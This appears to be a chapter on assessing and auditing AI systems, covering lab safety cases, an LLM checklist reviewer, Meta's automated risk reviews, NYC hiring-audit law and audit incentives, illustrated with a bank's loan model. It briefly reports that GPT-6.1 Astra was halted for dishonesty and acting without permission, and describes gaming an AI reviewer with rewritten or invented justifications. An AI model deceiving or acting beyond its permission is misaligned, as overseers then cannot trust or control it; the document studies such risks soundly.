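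The laboratories' gates resemble the bank's. Employees judge a product that their own employer wants to sell, and both organisations have to decide how much evidence is enough and can attach conditions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the same day as the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, even adopts the assurance case as a goal. The company thinks developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any run of advanced reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It accepts that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

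The biggest difference is scope. OpenAI's framework covers the most serious risks, such as a model that can carry out major cyberattacks by itself. An ethics assessment also covers ordinary harms, such as a refusal letter that doesn't mention appeals. A language model could pass every test for catastrophic risk and still explain loan refusals badly to people who write in their second language. The laboratory can't foresee every use its customers will find, so the bank can't substitute the laboratory's approval for its own assessment.

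The distinction isn't absolute. The faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were dishonesty and acting without permission, which an ordinary customer would also complain about.

The legal duties differ too. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those rules apply to developers of powerful models. A bank that assesses creditworthiness in the EU will have a separate duty under Article 27, however safe the underlying model is.

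### When AI writes the answers

A detailed answer used to be some evidence that a person had spent time on the question. Now a product manager can ask a language model for 300 words on credit scoring and recent immigrants, and get a sensible paragraph that sounds specific but would be true of almost any loan model. Reviewers should therefore give less weight to good prose and more to things they can check, such as a results file or a colleague who will confirm that a test took place.

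AI can make an assessment more accurate. If the bank connects a model to its project files, the model can copy the right figures from a test report, or flag that the team tested version 1 but is about to release version 2. A tired manager might copy the wrong figures or miss the version change. But if AI answers the questions, the team probably loses much of the awareness that comes from working through them. So it makes sense to let AI help with the evidence, and to have people write the claim and the reasons for accepting its limitations.

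AI can also review the answers. NeurIPS, the AI conference, requires authors to complete a checklist of 15 questions on topics such as reproducibility, ethics and the work's effects on society. They answer "Yes", "No" or "NA" and justify each answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a voluntary assistant, based on GPT-4, that was offered to authors in 2024. The assistant compared each answer with the full paper, wrote suggestions, and marked the answer as fine or needing improvement. Only the authors saw the results.

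Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant. It flagged at least 8 of the 15 answers in every submission as needing improvement, and 12 or more in over half of them, which gave authors little help in deciding what to fix first. Still, of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to make changes, though their expectations had been higher beforehand. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 cited inaccuracy and 14 cited excessive strictness. In one case, the assistant treated a thought experiment as a real one and requested details of the set-up.

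The researchers ran the assistant several times on the same papers. For 14 of the questions, its scores varied much less between runs than between papers, as they should. But its scores for whether the research followed the conference's code of ethics varied about as much between runs as between papers, so an ethics score from the assistant gave very little information about the paper.

Authors submitted 40 papers a second time and changed at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. Some of this was real improvement, since authors also reported adding details about experiments or correcting a wrong answer. But of the 35 survey responses that described changes, 14 were about improving the checklist justifications and only six were about adding details on experiments, data or computing. When authors rewrote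 a justification, the assistant's rating improved 13% of the time and got worse 5% of the time. When they left the answer and justification unchanged, it improved 7% of the time and got worse 12% of the time.

The researchers also tried to game the assistant and found that an author could get significantly more lenient ratings by having AI rewrite the justifications, and that invented justifications could raise the scores. Authors in the real experiment had no reason to do this, because the ratings didn't affect whether the conference accepted their papers, but a product team whose launch depends on an AI reviewer would have a strong reason.

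GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. However, the product team can use the current model too, and will write more persuasive justifications with it. The bank can make the review harder to game by giving the reviewing model test results and complaints directly from the bank's systems, so that the model doesn't depend on the team's description. The bank can also run each ethics question several times and send those with inconsistent ratings to a person. The AI's most useful output would be a list of claims without evidence, which a person can confirm in minutes.

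### Automated risk reviews at Meta

Meta planned to use AI reviews on a much larger scale. According to internal documents cited in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), a product team would in most cases fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision", in which AI identified the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself would then verify, before launch, that it had met those requirements.

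Meta planned to have AI carry out up to 90% of privacy and integrity reviews, except in the European Union because of its stricter laws, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* (2025) reported a former executive's warning that the company was "creating higher risks".

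Meta disputed this account. It told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, later spoke of "unfortunate mischaracterizations". In IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, the company said the changes were about building systems to handle a growing number of rules and had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. The two accounts are partly compatible. If 90% of product changes are small, a company could automate 90% of its reviews and still send every difficult case to a person. The accounts differ mainly on who decides that a case is low-risk and whether people would still review the sensitive areas. Public information does not make clear how much of the process Meta had automated by late 2026.

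An instant decision can be a good one. Canada's questionnaire also converts answers into requirements automatically, and many small changes don't need an hour of an expert's time. An overloaded human reviewer may do no better than an AI system. But Canada publishes its rules, whereas a language model may treat two similar projects differently without anyone knowing why.

The weak point in the process NPR described is that the product team both answers the questionnaire and later confirms that it has done what the AI asked. If the bank's loan team calls its model "decision support" and leaves out the branch applicants, nothing in its answers would prompt the AI to ask about the letter those applicants receive. A call-centre manager who has spent years taking calls from people who got that letter would ask about it.

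The bank could still give instant decisions on tools like the one that sorts office mail. To check whether the AI is missing anything, the bank could have people review a random tenth of the projects the AI rates low-risk, without telling them the AI's rating. If they find serious harms in more than one or two of these projects, the bank should go back to human screening until it understands why the AI missed them.

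## Auditing an assessment

The bank's release committee sees mostly what the product team chose to show it, but an auditor can examine the rest. Suppose an internal auditor opens the loan model's file eight months after launch. The auditor can ask whether the assessment exists, whether its answers are true, and whether it changed anything. Each question takes much more work than the one before, so the auditor may be tempted to stop early.

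### Three questions about one answer

During its discussion, the loan team learned that the refusal letter for branch applicants didn't mention appeals. The product manager promised to fix this, and the team wrote on the form, "Every refused applicant receives instructions for appealing to a person who can overturn the decision."

| Question | Evidence the auditor needs | What could still be wrong |
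|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | The completed item, with an owner and a date before the launch | The answer could be false |
| Is the answer true? | A random sample of refusal letters, a test appeal, and proof that the person who hears appeals can overturn a refusal | Applicants may not understand the instructions |
| Did it change anything? | The old and new letters, notes of the discussion, and the number of appeals and overturned refusals before and after | The bank might have changed the letter anyway |

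The auditor can answer the first question in minutes. For the second, if the auditor reads 50 randomly chosen letters and all contain the instructions, up to 6% of the bank's letters could still lack them, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that figure to 1%, the auditor would have to read about 300.

The third question is the hardest because it depends on what would have happened without the assessment. If branch appeals rise from two a month to forty, and staff overturn ten refusals, the new letter has clearly helped people. But if a regulator had complained about the old letter a month before the team's discussion, the team would probably have changed it without the assessment.

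### An audit procedure in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out one of the best-known procedures for auditing AI inside a company. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. They wanted auditors to examine a system before launch, since audits by outsiders usually come after it has affected people. They illustrate the procedure with an invented consultancy that has two clients, one wanting a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and the other wanting a model that screens reports of child abuse.

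In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the system is for and which ethical principles the company has committed to. They look at similar systems elsewhere and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be an annoyed or excluded customer, whereas an error by the screening model could leave a child in danger or separate a family.

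In the mapping stage, the auditors work out who built each part of the system and interview those people. They also begin listing ways the system could fail, using a method from safety engineering. The photo booth now looks less harmless, because it could fail autistic customers and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less common.

Next, the auditors collect documents and check them against a list. These include a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, and a datasheet, which is a similar document for a dataset. Some documents will be missing, and the auditors can either write these themselves or make the product team do it. The datasheet for the photo booth shows that 78% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

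In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed. They might give the screening model invented families that differ in income or race. They then rate each risk by likelihood and severity.

In the final stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and keep the automatic trigger off unless the customer agrees to it on screen. It might delay or cancel the screening model. The auditors file everything in a history of the design so someone can later reconstruct who decided what.

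Raji and colleagues describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Because both clients are invented, the paper shows what a thorough audit could contain but not what it would cost or how much harm it would prevent. It also leaves open which systems a company should audit. The auditors write the social impact assessment themselves, so someone else would have to check it.

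Internal audits have become more common since 2020, as the Deng review found, and companies can now check their procedures against the ISO standards. There is still little research on what happens when a company carries out an internal audit.

### What auditors do in practice

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-based Auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics audit of its AI. The company's main difficulties were getting decentralised departments to apply the same standards, deciding what the audit should cover, explaining it to staff, and measuring whether anything had improved. Earlier research had mostly dealt with metrics and ways of displaying results, which gave the company less trouble. Any large organisation introducing a new policy might face similar difficulties.

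The study covered only one company, which had supported Mökander's doctoral research, so a list of difficulties is more believable than favourable findings, which would deserve some suspicion.

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Auditing*, interviewed 34 people involved in AI ethics auditing in seven countries. The audits followed much the same stages as financial audits. They focused on bias, privacy and explainability, which are easier to treat as technical problems than questions such as whether a system should exist. Auditors seldom involved a wide range of affected people. Robust measures of success and external reporting were also rare. The auditors complained of too few staff, poor data systems and unclear regulations.

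An auditor like this would probably check the loan model's error rates and how the bank stores applicants' data, but might never talk to a refused applicant, who could say that the new letter is impossible to understand.

### When documents stand in for conduct

Symbolic compliance, which Selbst raised, has a longer history in employment law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without defining compliance. Employers wrote policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. These measures made an employer look fair whether or not it treated anyone differently.

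In 2011, Edelman and colleagues published an analysis of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated simply because it had antidiscrimination policies and procedures.

The law professor Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in data protection. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argued that companies' privacy policies, training records and impact assessments were replacing real protection for users. Software vendors had begun selling tools to produce this paperwork.

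*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, argues that auditors can make the problem worse. They often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then puts its effort into making that system easy to inspect. At the bank, an auditor might confirm that every project followed the fairness procedure and that a manager signed each form, without looking at a single refused application.

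Still, some of these structures do work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, examined 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making specific people responsible for diversity, through a committee or a dedicated post, did much more. That is a reason to give every action on the bank's form a named owner, although promoting managers is very different from testing models.

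### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results online, and notify applicants that they use such a tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The published summaries give researchers an unusual chance to study mandatory AI audits.

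The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and warrants a closer look. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

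Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for these documents in autumn 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 posted audits and 13 notices, and 11 employers had both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

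The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer for which the students found no audit or notice might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have sent the notice by email, put the documents where the students couldn't find them, or withheld an unfavourable audit.

The employer might also have decided that its tool isn't covered. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two companies use the same software but describe their procedures differently, it's possible that only one of them needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The bank's team could make the same claim by calling its model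 "decision support".

Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when nobody outside a company can tell whether a missing document is a violation. They conclude that researchers can't know whether the law is reducing discrimination.

Most employers in the study published nothing, although Edelman's theory would predict many reassuring documents. One reason may be that publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue the employer. Auditors told another group of researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took its report down before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

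The published audits have problems too. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. Some auditors used made-up test data, which the law allows when there isn't enough real data. In one case, the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results didn't measure how the tool treats people. One firm gave tools a "pass" even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

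Missing data can greatly change a result. Suppose 20 more people applied in the example above and didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If the tool selected all 20, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios would be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

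The law left a lot for auditors to decide. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules don't settle how auditors get access to an algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software for an auditing firm to carry out the required tests. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they too report problems, with unreliable data and with the groups the law covers.

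The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency in charge handled complaints badly and made mistakes when it reviewed employers' compliance. It found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same 32 companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), on a compliance website. The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The students had the same problem two years earlier.

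Timko and Schmidt, who write for a firm that carries out these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The agency has also gained money and staff and now enforces the city's rules more aggressively in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). It may take another count of employers to tell whether the stricter enforcement extends to hiring algorithms. The city has a similar weakness in its own use of AI. A state report, covered in August by City & State (2026), criticised it for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

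### An audit based on interviews

The New York audits reduce a hiring tool to a few ratios. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes a nearly opposite approach, a method for outsiders to audit AI projects that claim to benefit society or the environment. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), a research institute in Berlin, developed the method over about eight months with Greenpeace and another campaigning organisation.

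The auditors first read the project's documents and talk to independent experts in its field. They then conduct at least four interviews, with 218 standard questions in all, and can add interviews with users or affected people. The project's organisational lead answers questions about its purpose and its social, environmental and economic effects, and the technical lead answers questions about the model, the data and their energy use. The auditors ask, for example, what arguments lay behind important design decisions and who took part in making them, which a team that had simply ticked boxes would find hard to answer.

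The auditors then rate the project on 32 criteria, using a five-step colour scale from green to red, and show the ratings side by side.

The researchers tried the method on a project at their own institute and revised questions that had been hard to understand. They then audited two outside projects. Both used AI to support democracy, but the auditors still had to adapt some questions to each one. Most questions and all the criteria stayed the same, which the researchers think keeps the results comparable.

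The method has since changed, and HIIG's *Impact AI* now lists seven steps and 25 criteria. The institute has published its first report, on software that helps fact-checkers find claims worth checking. Züger told Döbereiner in *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple* that the criteria draw on the United Nations' principles for its own use of AI. One criterion is whether a simpler solution would do the job.

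These trials show that outsiders can carry out such an audit when a project cooperates, but it is too early to say whether the projects improve as a result. Participation is voluntary, as HIIG stressed when it invited new applicants in October 2026, so the method will mostly attract organisations willing to hear criticism. The auditors also rely heavily on what staff tell them, and experiments on the models themselves were still only planned when the paper appeared. An interviewer could learn that the bank's team had meant to change the refusal letter, but would need to see some letters to know whether it did.

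### Internal and external auditors

The loan model's auditor could be a bank employee, a firm the bank pays, or someone the bank didn't choose.

| | Bank employee | Firm the bank hires | Outsider the bank didn't choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff, data, old versions and drafts | Whatever the contract allows | Public documents and the product itself, unless the law gives more |
| Independence | Works for the same employer as the product team | Wants the next contract | Doesn't depend on the bank |
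| Main cost to the bank | Salaries | Fees, plus staff time to explain the system | Little, unless the bank has to cooperate |

Raji and colleagues favour internal audits largely because outsiders can often test only a finished model's outputs. They accept that internal auditors share an interest with the company and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Two of the authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a critical research paper. She says Google fired her, while Google called it a resignation. Google fired Mitchell two months later. Neither case was about an audit, but a company's auditors might reasonably conclude that criticism could put their jobs at risk.

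An outside auditor may not be independent if the company being audited pays for the audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

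A bank could copy the arrangement, although fairness is harder to measure than smoke. Its board could choose the outside firm, pay it a fixed fee and have somebody else repeat a few of its tests. If a full internal audit takes ten working days, auditing the twenty riskiest projects would take one person most of a year. The outside firm could then re-audit three of them, chosen at random.

AI can make some of this work easier. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to look for failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without AI assistants. With the assistants, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But people often accepted the assistants' judgements and draft reports with little change. Four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to know what the auditors had covered and whether a successful attack could be repeated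 after a fix. The bank should expect at least this information from anyone who audits its own chatbot.

### Measures of an assessment's effect

An organisation can also keep count of what its assessments achieve. Teams will notice which numbers matter, as law schools did, so it helps to think in advance about how they could game each one:

| Measure | How someone could game it | A check |
|---|---|---|
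| Design changes traced to an assessment | Leave an easy fault in the first draft, then "discover" it | Compare the change with plans dated before the assessment |
| Projects stopped | Count projects that had already lost their funding | Record who proposed stopping, and why, at the time |
| Promised actions finished on time | Promise very little, or reword the action until it is done | Judge the result against the original wording |
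| Answers that turn out to be true | Write answers too vague to be false | Count an answer nobody can test as a failure |
| Incidents the assessment missed | List every imaginable harm, or record incidents as ordinary complaints | Count a harm as foreseen only if it had an owner and a mitigation, and read a sample of complaints |

The last measure is probably the most informative, because it compares the assessment with what happened to people. Suppose the bank records 20 incidents in a year and its assessments missed 8 of them, or 40%. The bank can read those 8 files and look for a pattern, such as harms that only branch applicants suffer. The percentage alone is less useful, since teams could improve it by padding their forms, and the number of recorded incidents might rise only because the bank had made it easier to complain.

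The number of stopped projects is also hard to interpret. If the bank never stops one, its assessments may be too weak to stop bad projects, or its teams may be dropping bad ideas before they fill in a form. A few interviews with product managers would help to show which is happening. The internal audit department should collect all these figures, because the ethics office has a budget to defend and would want the assessments to look effective.
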